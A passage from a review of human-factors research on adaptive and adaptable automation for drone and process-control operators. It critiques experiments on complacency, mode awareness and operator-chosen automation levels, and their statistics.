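The drone found 20 possible targets per mission. The participant had to open a close-up view of each one and label it as enemy or unknown within six seconds, or it disappeared. The ground vehicle stopped seven times, either at a place of interest or at an obstacle, and waited for the participant to look at its camera picture and tell it to continue or go round. Over the radio, she had to acknowledge her own call sign, ignore others, and answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether there were enemy troops in a certain sector. Meanwhile,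 eight times per mission, an icon on the map jumped two grid squares, and she had to press the space bar if she noticed.

These jumps were hard to see. In a preliminary experiment without automation, people detected 35.2 per cent of them while working on the drone's targets, and only 13.3 per cent when the ground vehicle had just stopped and its status bar was flashing. Increasing the number of targets from 10 to 20 cut detection during the drone task from 42.2 to 28.1 per cent.

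In the main experiment, each participant completed four missions without any aid. In four others, which the paper calls static, software took over identifying the drone's targets halfway through. In the other four, the adaptive missions, the system switched on the same aid at the same point if the participant had caught less than 50 per cent of the first four icon changes. A spoken and written message announced the aid, which then stayed on until the end of the mission. Because participants had no say in whether the aid came on, this is adaptive automation, and the experiment does not test delegation.

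The table gives the average results. The results for icon changes and questions come from the second half of each mission, when the aid could be on.

| | No aid | Static | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icon changes detected | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Questions answered correctly | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Rated workload (0 to 100) | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

Both the static and the adaptive aid improved all three measures compared with no aid. The adaptive aid also did better than the static one on icon changes (p < 0.02) and workload (p < 0.001), but the difference on the questions was not statistically significant. That measure is imprecise because each half of a mission included only two questions. People without the aid scored 29.7 per cent on these yes-or-no questions, where guessing would give about 50 per cent, which suggests that they left many unanswered. The questions may therefore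 have partly measured whether people had time to reply.

### An advantage without an obvious cause

Adaptive automation is meant to help only people who need it, but nearly everyone in this experiment qualified for help. The threshold was 50 per cent detection, while average detection in the preliminary experiment had ranged from 9.4 to 43.8 per cent, depending on the condition. The aid came on in 60 of the 64 adaptive missions.

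In those 60 missions, people received the same aid from the same point as in the static missions. Parasuraman and colleagues found the same results when they left out the participants who had not received the aid. Targeting the aid therefore cannot explain why people detected more changes in the adaptive condition. They detected about 2.4 more of the 16 icon changes each person faced in the second halves of the four missions.

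The gain could be due to chance, although people also answered their call signs faster and more accurately in the adaptive missions. Participants may also have worked out that missing changes brought help, and looked at the map differently as a result. The paper reports that they knew the aid might come on, but not whether they knew what triggered it. It also reports the share of changes that people caught but not how often they pressed the key when nothing had changed, so some of the gain could come from a greater readiness to press.

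Parasuraman and colleagues also argue that adaptive aid evens out differences between people. In the first set of missions with the easier radio task, three participants did well enough at the start to receive no aid, and the 13 who received it caught up with them in the second half. But the system had sorted people by a test of only four icon changes, in which noticing one more by chance adds 25 percentage points. High and low scorers on so short a test both tend to score closer to the average on the next one, even without aid.

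In the "static" condition, the aid's role changed halfway through every mission, so this was not fixed automation in the usual sense. No group had the aid throughout. The experiment therefore compares a scheduled change with a triggered one. Its clearest result is that people have more attention for the map when the aid takes over a demanding task. The experiment provides no evidence about complacency, because the paper describes no errors by the aid that participants could have missed.

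Outside the laboratory, a trigger of this kind needs some performance to measure. In their 2007 paper on army command and control, Parasuraman and colleagues warned that performance measures can take from tens of seconds to many minutes to reveal a problem, and that testing operators might give them another task. They also described a trade-off between letting the system change the level, which may make its behaviour unpredictable and so could reduce awareness, and leaving the decision to the operator, which adds to her workload.

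### Whether the timing matters

There is some evidence that the timing of an aid's changes matters. The same 2007 paper describes an experiment by Hilburn and colleagues in which military air traffic controllers had software for planning aircraft descents. Pupil and heart-rate measurements indicated lower workload when the aid appeared only in heavy traffic than when it was always on or appeared only in light traffic. Because the aid's role also changed when it appeared only in light traffic, change alone was not enough to reduce workload. However, these measurements concern workload, and lower workload does not necessarily make controllers more watchful.

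Air Force researchers studied the timing of changes in the level of automation, using the drone simulator from their route-planning work. In two experiments that Ruff and Calhoun summarise, the system adjusted the level for one task, analysing camera images, according to how well people were doing on five kinds of task. The researchers compared this with a constant level.

In the first experiment, people did better on the image task and on other tasks when the level of automation could change, and they preferred this to a constant level. But the system raised the level more often than it lowered it, so they may have benefited from more automation. In the second experiment, the level could fall more easily, which kept people at lower levels. They were still faster and more accurate on the image task than with the constant level. More automation is therefore a less likely explanation, but the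 changes themselves might have kept people alert.

*Evaluation of an Adaptive Automation Trigger Based on Task Performance*, an Air Force thesis by Crystal Miller (2013), describes a rule for changing the level of automation automatically. The system compares the time taken for each completed task with a three-second window around the average. A slow response adds one point to a running tally, a fast one subtracts a point, and a response within the window changes nothing. The system raises the level of automation if the tally reaches 5 and lowers it if the tally reaches 0. The tally starts at 2 and returns to 2 after each change of level.

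Consider an operator whose true performance never varies and whose responses outside the window are equally likely to be fast or slow. Her tally is then a random walk that starts two steps above one limit and three steps below the other. The standard results for such a walk are

$$P(\text{next change lowers the level}) = \frac{3}{2+3} = 0.6$$

$$\text{average number of points before a change} = 2 \times 3 = 6$$

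Each 15-minute mission in the thesis contained 74 scored tasks. Even if half of the responses fell within the window, the system could change the level several times in a mission without any change in how well the operator was coping. Changes would be less frequent once the level reached the top or bottom of its range, but many that seem to reflect performance may be due to chance.

The rule also judged operators only by speed, so one who checked every image carefully would receive more automation, while one who approved images without looking would receive less. Having less automation might counteract the second operator's complacency, but only by accident, because the rule would count her quick, careless approvals as good performance.

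Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive Automation for Multiple Aerial Vehicle Supervisory Control*, tested whether the earlier gains had come from changing the level at all, rather than from tying the changes to performance. The level changed in response to performance for one group of participants, and over time for the other, at a rate taken from an earlier experiment with performance-based changes. Performance did not differ significantly between the groups, although the performance-based group had significantly more changes of level.

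This result fits the idea that any change of level helps, whatever triggers it. But we would also expect it if the trigger responded largely to luck, because performance-based changes would then be nearly as arbitrary as timed ones. The experiment had 24 participants, 12 in each group, so it would have had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if that difference was about 1.2 standard deviations or more, which is very large. It also had no group whose level never changed, so it cannot show that either kind of change helped.

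### What a yoked experiment would settle

Ruff and colleagues recommended a follow-up with a yoked design, in which the system would adjust one participant's automation level according to her performance and give her partner the same levels at the same times. This would remove the difference in the number of changes that complicates their experiment. If the first participant did better, it would be because the changes matched her performance. If the pair did equally well, and the experiment was large enough to detect a useful difference, designers would have little reason to build a system that monitors the operator's performance.

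Such an experiment would still say nothing about delegation, because neither participant would control the automation. Testing delegation requires a group who set their own levels, a yoked group who receive those levels, and a group whose level stays constant at about the average that the first group chose. Suppose these groups caught 65, 58 and 50 per cent of automation errors respectively. The total advantage of flexibility would be

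$$65 - 50 = (58 - 50) + (65 - 58) = 8 + 7$$

percentage points. The 8 points would come from the change in the automation's role, which a system could provide. The other 7 would come from the operator's control or from better timing, two explanations that replaying her own earlier settings to her would help to separate.

If instead the yoked group caught 70 per cent and those in control caught 65, changing levels would help, but the work of choosing them would reduce the benefit. Advocates of adaptive automation would then have the better case, even though flexible automation still beat fixed.

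### Operators who set their own levels

Kidwell and colleagues (2012) used the same Air Force simulator to compare automation levels set by the operator with levels set by the system. In some missions, the system adjusted the level for the image task according to performance. In others, participants could change it at any time in a window on the screen. Setting the level themselves increased participants' workload, but it improved change detection and made them more confident.

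Ruff and Calhoun describe average change detection as slightly better, and average time on the image task as slightly longer, when people set the level themselves. They suggest that delegating may keep the operator involved and alert to unexpected events, but that managing the levels adds work. Both advocates and critics of delegation would predict this trade-off. The higher confidence does not necessarily reflect better awareness.

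The comparison does not directly test fixed automation, because the level could change in both conditions. If system-set levels made people less aware than a constant level would have, operators could do better setting their own levels than with system-set ones, but no better than with fixed automation. The earlier Air Force experiments found that people did better with system-set levels than with a constant level, but those experiments used other outcomes and other participants. Combining the two results to conclude that operator-set levels are better than a constant level would assume that both advantages hold for change detection.

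The two conditions may also have involved different amounts of automation. Highly extraverted participants tended to choose the highest level, in which the software acted unless they vetoed its recommendation, while less extraverted ones tended to choose a medium level that required their consent. Ruff and Calhoun describe this correlation as very strong. Participants seem to have chosen partly by temperament, which may not have led them to the level at which they would notice the most.

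Control can also be shared between the operator and the system. In their 2007 paper, Parasuraman and colleagues recommended that early adaptive systems leave authority with the operator, either by asking permission before taking over a task or by announcing that they will take it over unless the operator objects. The US Army has since tested a similar arrangement with pilots of crewed aircraft.

In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025), 24 Army aviators completed four sessions of a standard set of simultaneous computer tasks. When a model of the pilot's workload triggered automation, the system offered to take over a task in half of the sessions and forced the handover in the other half. The display either showed what the automation was doing and why, or omitted this information.

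Pilots understood the situation better during transitions when handovers were voluntary (p < 0.001), the largest reported effect on awareness. The informative display increased workload (p = 0.002), and pilots understood and anticipated events better without it (p = 0.005). Voluntary handovers with the sparse display gave the best results overall, and forced handovers with the informative display gave the worst. The results therefore support letting the operator control handovers, but not the assumption that more explanation always helps.

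The experiment still does not separate the effect of control from the effect of timing. A pilot who can refuse a handover can also delay it until she has finished reading a gauge, whereas a forced handover may interrupt her. Pilots with and without a choice may also have spent different amounts of time with the automation on.

Vogl and colleagues also report that voluntary handovers reduced excessive monitoring of automated tasks and brought reliance closer to the appropriate level. Checking less is sensible when the automation is reliable but looks like complacency when it fails. Aviators managing tasks in one cockpit also do not have to divide their attention among remote vehicles, where delegation might cause them to neglect one.

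### Losing track of the settings

The operator has to know the current levels of automation, whether the operator or the system changes them. The clearest evidence comes from the Air Force experiments, described earlier, in which people assigned tasks to drones and then planned their routes. In the first experiment, people completed both steps faster when the steps had the same level of automation. They reported fairly low workload, so the researchers repeated the experiment with more frequent and more difficult tasks. Matched levels again led to better performance on several tasks, which Ruff and Calhoun attributed to better mode awareness.

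Confusion about the settings is a reasonable explanation, but moving from a step that the software mostly handles to one that needs many manual selections may also slow people down, even when they know what the software will do at each step. Stopping the simulation and asking operators what the software will do next would help to distinguish the two explanations.

The second experiment also produced some evidence of complacency. With highly automated routing, people missed an error that came after a series of correct routes. With less automation, the route planner's reliability affected their performance less, probably because they did more of the planning themselves. A third experiment varied the reliability of both steps and required people to inspect each route on the map instead of only confirming its parameters. Again, the level of automation set for one task could affect performance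 on others.

These findings create a problem for flexible automation. In the valley, an operator who distrusts the route planner might lower its level to stay alert to its mistakes, but leave the choice of drone fully automatic because that works well. Each decision is sensible, but together they create the kind of mixed setting in which the Air Force participants did worse. If a second lorry appears twenty minutes later and the software assigns drone 1, she may assume it has also planned the route and turn to the radio, while the drone keeps circling because the route still needs her input.

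Making the change herself helps the operator at first, but the advantage may not last. She chose the setting for the first lorry, and once that job is over, little reminds her that the setting is still active. When the system makes the change, an announcement like the one in the reconnaissance experiment can help her notice it.

The number of possible mismatches grows quickly as designers offer finer control. With two tasks and three levels for each, there are nine combinations, three of which are matched. With four tasks, there are

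$$3^4 = 81$$

combinations, and still only three in which all the levels are the same. It is not even obvious what "the same" means. Ruff and Calhoun ask whether software that offers alternatives for assigning drones is at the same level as software that offers alternative routes. A designer could reduce the problem by letting the operator choose from a few tested combinations, as a play might, but she would then lose some of the freedom that was supposed to keep her engaged.

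People also cope better with changes whose reasons they can understand. Some participants in the earlier Air Force experiments had found they could keep the level of automation low by quickly finishing easy, unimportant tasks and neglecting the difficult image task. In a study of 32 participants, Crystal Miller therefore compared the simple tally with one that gave important tasks more weight. For instance, a slow response to an unidentified aircraft counted five times as much as one to a routine check on a drone's health. The weighting did not significantly improve overall performance, but the automation surprised people significantly less, and they tended to feel that its changes matched their performance.

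## Adaptable automation in process control and other laboratory tasks

Most of the vehicle experiments measured how well a mission went, so researchers had to infer how closely the operator had been watching. Simulated control rooms and cockpits allow more direct measurement. Experimenters can make an aid fail at a chosen moment, and some simulations log which gauges the operator opened before accepting the aid's advice. Several of these experiments gave people no control over the automation, but they still help explain why people stop checking. Advocates of delegation need to show that letting operators choose the automation's role prevents this.

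### Software that fails at a steady rate

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported two experiments in which 40 people used a simple flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. They tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while software monitored the system for malfunctions. They also had to catch the malfunctions that the software missed.

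The software caught a constant share of malfunctions for some participants and a share that alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants whose software had constant reliability were much worse at catching its failures than those whose software varied. When participants had only the monitoring task, they caught failures efficiently whether or not reliability varied, which fits the later view that complacency depends on competing tasks.

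In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) describe an experiment with 24 people that appears to be the first of the two. Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions. Software with constant reliability caught 14 of them for half of its users and 9 for the other half, while software with varying reliability switched between those two rates. When the software missed a malfunction, a green "OK" light stayed on and the person had ten seconds to spot the problem and press a key.

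After the fourth block, people whose software varied in reliability caught more than 80 per cent of the failures, while those whose software had constant reliability continued to catch few. The researchers switched the software off for the last 20 minutes. The constant-reliability group then caught more malfunctions than before, but fewer than the other group.

The number of failures does not explain the gap. Over any two successive blocks, people whose automation had constant reliability had either 4 or 14 failures to catch, while those whose automation varied had 9. The people with 14 did not do significantly better than the people with 4, and the two groups together did worse than the people with 9. Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted the gap from psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form a fixed view of a device that always behaves the same way, and then stop questioning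 that view.

The experimenters' script made all the changes in this experiment, and it varied how often the software failed. A designer would not make a route planner unreliable for half of every hour to keep a supervisor alert. Automation whose role the operator can alter also makes the work less monotonous, but if it works equally well at every setting, its failure rate stays the same. The variety in the work may be too little to keep people checking the automation.

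### Ten minutes of manual control

A more practical way to break the monotony is to give the automated task back to the person for a while. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, had people track a target and manage fuel for three 30-minute sessions while software monitored the engine. In the middle of the second session, everyone in one group took over the engine task for ten minutes. In another group, only people who had performed below a set standard took it over. The control groups left it to the software throughout.

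During the first 40 minutes with the software, every group detected few of its failures. After the ten minutes of manual control, both the scheduled group and the group with the performance standard detected significantly more. The scheduled group's improvement is better evidence that manual control helped, because some of the people who fell below the standard would probably have improved anyway.

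The scheduled group changed over at set times, and the other group changed over according to a rule about performance. An operator with adaptable automation could choose to take the task back for the same ten minutes, but she would have to notice that her attention had slipped or make a habit of taking over. Someone who has stopped checking because the automation seems to work has little reason to do either. The result is therefore better evidence for changing the automation's role than for letting the operator decide when to change it.

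However, regular changes do not guarantee close supervision. In another experiment in the 1992 report, software took over one of three tasks in ten-minute blocks, between periods when people did all three by hand. The experimenters planted small errors in the automated task, such as a slow drift of the target, and asked people to report them after each block. People reported 50 per cent of the errors in tracking, 40 per cent in monitoring and 25 per cent in fuel management. They may have noticed others but forgotten them by the end of the block.

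O'Hara and Higgins (2020) reviewed the wider literature for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in *Adaptive Automation*. They concluded that automation which changes its own role helps operators recognise and recover from its failures, but that research on this is limited.

### Four ways to run a chemical plant

In *Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation*, Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues (2015) let people choose how much to automate. At Idaho National Laboratory, a US government centre for nuclear research, 16 employees, including four former process operators, ran a simulated plant that mixed a chemical for two customers. They had to keep seven readings (tank levels, a temperature and two concentrations) within set limits.

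All participants worked under four arrangements. Under manual control, they set every pump and valve themselves. Under intermediate automation, the software warned them when a reading was about to leave its range and proposed a remedy, which they could confirm or ignore. Under adaptable automation, they could hand over any of four sections of the plant to the software, provided they had also handed over everything upstream. Under automatic control, the software ran the whole plant, but they could take back individual pumps and valves.

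Before the main experiment, each participant had to run the plant by hand for ten minutes without a safety shutdown. A typical participant then dealt with 32 pump faults, eight under each arrangement. Sometimes the automation failed, and sometimes a pump gradually lost flow without explicit warning. Participants had to step in for every fault.

The table gives the average number of seconds, out of one minute, for which readings were out of range. It also gives the score, out of 6, on questions about recent events that the researchers asked while the simulation was frozen.

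| | Manual | Intermediate | Adaptable | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After a change in a customer's order | 8.0 | 6.7 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| After a fault | 5.8 | 7.0 | 11.9 | 16.7 |
| Knowledge of recent events | 5.81 | 5.74 | 5.74 | 5.73 |

Adaptable automation kept most of the benefit of automatic control when a customer changed an order. But people handled faults less well with it than with intermediate automation, and knew no more about recent events. Le Blanc and colleagues had predicted that people would do better on both with adaptable automation, and concluded that it had fulfilled half of its promise. Their earlier experiment, in which 101 students each spent an hour on a harder version of the task, had found no difference between the two kinds of automation.

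The experiment reports the averages without significance tests, and performance varied more between participants than between automation arrangements. In the minute after a fault, the best participant had readings out of range for an average of 2 seconds and the worst for 35. The worst also had 23 safety shutdowns in 29 faults, roughly half of all the shutdowns that followed faults in the experiment. Shutdowns were about twice as frequent with adaptable as with intermediate automation, but these figures depend heavily on that one participant.

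Le Blanc and colleagues do not report how much of the plant people handed over when they could choose. A rough estimate is possible if we treat adaptable automation as a simple mixture of manual and automatic control. To produce the figure of 2.2 seconds after a change of order, the automatic share would have to be

$$\frac{8.0-2.2}{8.0-1.0} \approx 0.83$$

With the same share, the expected time out of range after a fault would be

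$$5.8 + 0.83 \times (16.7-5.8) \approx 14.8 \text{ seconds}$$

The actual figure was 11.9. Repeating the calculation with the figures for the minute before a change of order and the minute of the change gives 15.6 and 13.1 seconds. People with adaptable automation may therefore have coped with faults a little better than expected from the amount of automation, as advocates of delegation would hope. The evidence is weak because the estimate is crude and based on only 16 people.

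The intermediate software warned people when a reading was about to leave its range and the adaptable software did not, so some of the intermediate arrangement's advantage may have come from the warnings. Automatic control was partly flexible because people could switch any pump to manual with two clicks. The experiment therefore compared two ways of taking work back from the software, by section and by component, more than it compared flexible with fixed automation.

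The awareness questions were too easy to show differences between the automation arrangements. When asked which of the seven readings were currently out of range, people averaged 6.92 out of 7, and "none" was often the right answer because the plant was running well. On the self-rating scale SART, they rated the plant as most stable, least complex and least variable under adaptable automation, and said it left them the most spare mental capacity. However, the plant was the same and the events were comparable across arrangements, and people answered questions about recent events no better under adaptable automation.

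### People who check and still miss the error

Dietrich Manzey's group in Berlin studied how operators check automation. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) used a simulation of a space capsule's life-support system, which ran by itself until something broke. A master alarm then sounded, and the operator had to find the cause and order the right repair. To see a tank level, a flow rate or a history graph, she had to click on it, and it stayed visible for ten seconds. Meanwhile, she recorded carbon dioxide levels every minute and answered occasional prompts.

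In the first experiment, Manzey and colleagues divided 56 engineering students into four groups of 14. One group had no aid. The other three had an aid that diagnosed each fault. For one group it gave only the diagnosis, for another it also listed recommended actions, and for the third it also carried out those actions once the student confirmed them. The researchers warned all three aided groups that the aid could be wrong and told them to check its diagnoses.

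The aid gave 18 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one. Six of the 14 students who received only diagnoses followed the wrong one, as did seven of the 14 who also received recommendations and five of the 14 whose aid carried out the repairs. Thirteen of the 14 students without an aid diagnosed the same fault correctly, so having an aid clearly led people into the error. The error rate did not differ significantly with how much the aid did, but groups of 14 are too small to rule out a difference. An approximate 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between the recommendation and repair groups runs from 51 percentage points more errors with recommendations to 22 points fewer.

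Before the aid's wrong diagnosis, students had opened on average 93.5 per cent of the readings they needed to verify its advice, and this figure did not fall over time. By that measure, they were hardly complacent. The exception was the most complicated faults, where students could verify the advice only by trying a control action and watching its effect. Students whose aid did the repairs skipped this step more often.

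Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading that contradicted it. These 11 spent no longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, whereas students who caught the error slowed down. Manzey and colleagues suspected that the 11 had looked at the numbers without taking them in, which they could not have detected just by counting the readings each student opened.

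To test this suspicion, they gave 88 other students the most automated aid and stopped the simulation as soon as each had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis. Eleven accepted it. Six of them had not opened all the readings they needed. The other five had, but only one of them could report what the readings had shown. Three of the other four said that a nitrogen flow had been normal, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when it had been much lower. Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four could not recall all the readings they had checked.

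This experiment also tested the effect of having seen the aid fail. The aid gave half of the students one wrong diagnosis at the start. Two of these 44 accepted the later wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 who had not seen the aid fail before. Manzey and colleagues report this difference as significant (p < 0.03), but Fisher's exact test gives about 0.049, so the evidence is only moderately strong. Whether the aid gave 5 or 20 correct diagnoses just before the failure made no significant difference.

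The early failure affected behaviour for longer than it affected trust. Students who had experienced it regained their initial level of trust after about 20 correct diagnoses, but they continued to open 97.4 per cent of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0 per cent for students who had not experienced it. All the students had received a warning, but the warning alone had less effect than the warning and the failure together.

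The most awkward finding for advocates of delegation is that these students looked at the nitrogen flow without seeing it. An interface can make an operator inspect a route before she calls a play, but she may inspect it in the same way. The argument for delegation requires her to compare the display with her own expectation. If the software supplied that expectation by proposing a plan that she merely approved, she is likely to see what the plan leads her to expect.

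### Recommending and acting

Other researchers have found that the aid's role does matter. Manzey and colleagues describe a study by Sarter and Schroeder in which an aid told pilots what kind of ice was on the aircraft and, in one version, also recommended a response. Wrong information made pilots perform worse with both versions, but more so when the aid recommended a response. Rovira and colleagues found a similar pattern in a simulated military command task, where wrong advice did the most harm when the aid named a single best decision.

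An earlier experiment by Lorenz and colleagues with the life-support task found the opposite. Their most automated aid carried out its repairs unless the operator vetoed them within a fixed time. People using it spent longer checking the diagnosis than people whose aid only recommended actions, perhaps because, unlike Manzey's students, they could not speed up the repair by agreeing quickly. Manzey's students with the most automated aid spent less time checking.

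In 2022, Tatasciore and colleagues reported that people were less likely to detect a failure when automation acted by itself than when it recommended an action. This need not conflict with Manzey's result, because even the most automated aid in the Berlin study waited for the student to confirm its plan. Operators who must give consent have a chance to check the plan first, although they may not use it, and they lose that chance when automation acts by itself.

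Adaptable automation usually offers both settings. In the valley, the operator might let the software send drones without asking because she is busy with the radio. Under that setting, she is least likely to notice that it sent the wrong one. She would have a good reason for her choice, and the time saved may be worth the risk, but choosing the setting herself does not remove its weakness.

### When people decide how much help to use

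Patton, Clegg and colleagues (2025), in *(Some) Benefits in Operator Decisions to Use AI After Experiencing Optimal Outcomes*, begin by observing that operators prefer to choose when to use an aid but seldom use it appropriately. Operators also tend to gather too little evidence before they decide. They can make either mistake without the other, for example by using the aid at the right times but acting on too few observations.

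Participants in their experiment collected evidence about the movements of ships, with help from a machine-learning aid. During training, the researchers required them to collect a lot of evidence and to use the aid. Later, participants chose how much evidence to collect and whether to use the aid. They collected less evidence and used the aid less often than during training, but performed better than in trials without the aid.

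Patton and colleagues conclude that early experience of a good strategy can improve people's later decisions. This is encouraging for adaptable automation because it suggests a simple remedy that leaves the operator free to choose. But better performance than in unaided trials could come partly from the aid itself. The clearest test would compare people who had the training with people who had the same aid and the same freedom but no training. People also drifted back towards deciding on less evidence, which suggests that the training would need repeating.

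*Perceptions of Difficulty in an Automation-Supported Task* (2025) considers the possibility that people make poor choices because they misjudge how hard a task is. If so, an operator might keep a task that she wrongly thinks is easy and perform it badly. She might also keep a task because she likes it. Morrison (1993), in *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program*, summarised Navy research on cockpit automation and advised designers to automate the harder or less rewarding tasks, because pilots are inclined to do the easier or more rewarding ones themselves.

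This inclination could mislead a supervisor of drones. Steering a camera is more satisfying than comparing fuel estimates, so she may keep the camera and leave fuel planning to the software. That division is sensible if the software plans fuel well, but not if the camera work leaves her no time to notice that it has used the wrong wind forecast. Showing her more clearly how difficult each task is would not help much if she kept the camera because she enjoyed it. Practice in which she had to divide the work differently, and saw the result, might help more.

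### From gauges and tanks to drones

The detection rates in these experiments do not carry over to vehicles. Software in the flight simulation failed between two and seven times in ten minutes, and people had ten seconds to notice each failure. A drone's route planner might work for weeks without a serious error, which gives its operator far more reason to stop checking. On the other hand, a drone that leaves its route may stay off it for several minutes, so the operator has more chances to notice and might eventually detect an error that would have counted as a miss in the laboratory.

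The plant and drone tasks differ less in the number of things to watch than it seems, but how those things are connected also matters. The Idaho plant had seven readings in a single process. A pump that lost flow also changed the level and concentration in the tank it fed, so a person could notice the fault in more than one place. Three drones on patrol are largely independent, so the operator has to look at drone 2 to see that it is photographing the wrong side of a barn. In this respect her work is closer to watching separate gauges, the task in which constant reliability made people miss so much.

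Faults were also easier to recognise in the process simulations than many vehicle faults would be. The life-support system signalled that something had broken, and its readings contradicted the wrong diagnosis. In Idaho, the display highlighted any reading that left its range. A useless photograph triggers no alarm, and a camera picture may be ambiguous even on close inspection. If trained students could look at an unambiguous reading and instead remember the number the aid had led them to expect, drone supervisors will probably make the same mistake with pictures.

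The Idaho result on adaptable automation transfers less well because the choice was so limited. People switched sections of the plant between manual and automatic. They did not give the software a goal, rule out a method or set a sequence of steps, so switching a section required little thought about what the automation would do next. An operator who sends a drone up the east ridge and away from the village has at least pictured the flight. The Idaho experiment is a reason not to assume that any operator-controlled switch keeps people ready for faults, but it is weaker evidence against plays.

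Few of the participants had much experience. In Idaho, the average time out of range after a fault fell from 15.1 seconds on the first day of testing to 8.1 on the fourth, so a short experiment may exaggerate a regular operator's difficulties. Professional drone crews should know their equipment better. But being good at handling faults doesn't necessarily make them ready to look for faults, and *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found complacency in experts too. Training could expose crews to staged failures, as it did for Manzey's students. The benefit lasted through two hours of testing, but Manzey and colleagues caution that in real work such effects develop over months and years.

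## Demonstrations, flight trials and field use

Experimenters choose what goes wrong in a laboratory study and when, whereas real vehicles fail unpredictably and an operator may wait hours before anything happens. Developers have tried delegation with flying aircraft, realistic control stations and military pilots, but mostly to find out whether their systems worked. When everything goes well in a demonstration, researchers learn little about what the operator would have missed if something had gone wrong.

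### Plays with real aircraft

The US Army's Aeroflightdynamics Directorate, which had sponsored laboratory work on plays, demonstrated its delegation control system (DELCON) at Fort Ord, California, in April 2009. One interface controlled a small Yamaha helicopter, a ground robot and two simulated drones. The helicopter and the robot had to coordinate the delivery of a load slung beneath the helicopter, where wind and timing matter more than in simulation.

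In May 2011, the directorate and Boeing ran a second demonstration at Fort Hunter Liggett, this time with two real aircraft and two simulated ones. The plays covered route reconnaissance, convoy support and help for troops under fire. In one version of the last play, one drone watches over the soldiers and looks for a way out, another gives a wider view of the area, and a third drops medical supplies. The operator starts all three jobs with a single command and has to notice if any of them goes wrong.

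After 2009, the developers listed low workload and high situation awareness among the system's features, which was a claim about the design rather than a measurement. The 2011 demonstration was intended to record operators' performance and workload in realistic missions, but operators could perform well with low workload and still have poor situation awareness.

MUSCIT, a US Air Force demonstration, also combined live and simulated drones. Simulating some drones is a sensible way to give one person a large fleet without paying for a real one. However, a simulated drone fails only in ways its programmers allow, so in a mission with two live and two simulated aircraft, only the live ones can fail in ways nobody planned.

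### A dozen vehicles, and then hundreds

IMPACT is the most ambitious of the later control stations. In *Intelligent Multi-Unmanned Vehicle Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies (Impact)*, Draper, Calhoun and colleagues (2017) describe it as a prototype for one operator controlling many kinds of vehicle. The operator calls a play, and the software helps choose the vehicles, plans their routes and recommends courses of action. Draper and colleagues concluded from their evaluations that this helps the operator effectively manage a dozen simulated vehicles defending a military base.

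In one evaluation, eight people each completed four hour-long missions with 12 vehicles, using either the IMPACT interface or a baseline interface, at two levels of complexity. They performed better with IMPACT and preferred it. But the two interfaces also differed in how they presented the work, so the result does not isolate the effect of letting operators direct the automation.

A dozen vehicles also change what an operator can reasonably check. Suppose she spends half her time looking at the vehicles in turn, for five seconds each. The time before she returns to the same one is

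$$\frac{12 \times 5}{0.5} = 120 \text{ seconds}$$

compared with 30 seconds if she had three vehicles. A fault that begins just after she looks away will go unseen for up to two minutes, however well she understands the plan. Delegation can shorten that wait only if it leaves her more time for checking or tells her which vehicle to check first.

After evaluating IMPACT's task manager, the part of the display that organises the operator's jobs, the developers redesigned how it presented information so that operators would be more aware. A favourable result for one version of the interface may therefore not apply to the next, which nobody has yet tested.

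OFFSET, a DARPA programme that ended in 2021, aimed to use swarms of up to 250 small air and ground robots in cities, and held exercises with real robots at urban training sites. With a swarm that large, the commander chooses a tactic and the software decides which robots carry it out. She cannot know what each robot is doing, and often does not need to, because another can replace one that breaks down. To test her awareness, it would be more useful to ask whether the swarm still has enough working robots to surround a building, or which street it has left unwatched, than to ask where drone 2 is.

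### Awareness in the headline

Developers' announcements often mention situation awareness but may go on to describe other benefits. The U.S. Army's *Unmanned aerial system improves situational awareness and mission performance* presents SCORCH, a system that lets an air mission commander manage up to three drones at once. According to the announcement, SCORCH speeds up mission tasks without adding workload.

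Those gains are useful to a helicopter commander, but she might finish sooner only because the software has taken over checks she used to make.

### Where pilots look for their drones

*Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response to Understand Situational Awareness* (Shillig, Tschurtschenthaler and Schulte, 2025) describes an experiment at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich that measured a narrow part of situation awareness. Five professional military helicopter pilots, with an average of 2,265 flight hours, sat in a helicopter simulator and used touchscreens to send drones to fly, reconnoitre or attack. They began with one drone and gradually received more, up to seven.

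Occasionally, the pilot received a message to look at a particular drone. Six cameras tracked the pilot's eyes, and the researchers replayed the recordings at a tenth of normal speed to measure how long each pilot took to find the drone. A pilot who already knows where the drone is should look straight at it instead of searching the map. The table gives the response times in seconds.

| Drones | Responses | Median | Mean | Standard deviation |
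|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 16 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 7 | 14 | 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.71 |

Shillig and colleagues concluded that pilots lose track of their drones when they have more than two, far fewer than the five to seven the researchers had expected. The data don't support such a definite limit. None of the ten comparisons between numbers of drones was statistically significant, and the smallest p-value was 0.17. The median response was almost as fast with four drones as with two, and the mean response was slightly faster.

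The researchers argue that a few very slow responses early on, probably caused by too little training, hid a real decline between two drones and three. They may be right, since the pilots were still learning the system with two drones. But the statistical test compares ranks, so an extremely slow response counts for little more than a moderately slow one. Because every pilot started with fewer drones and moved up to more, practice may also have hidden some of the harm from adding drones.

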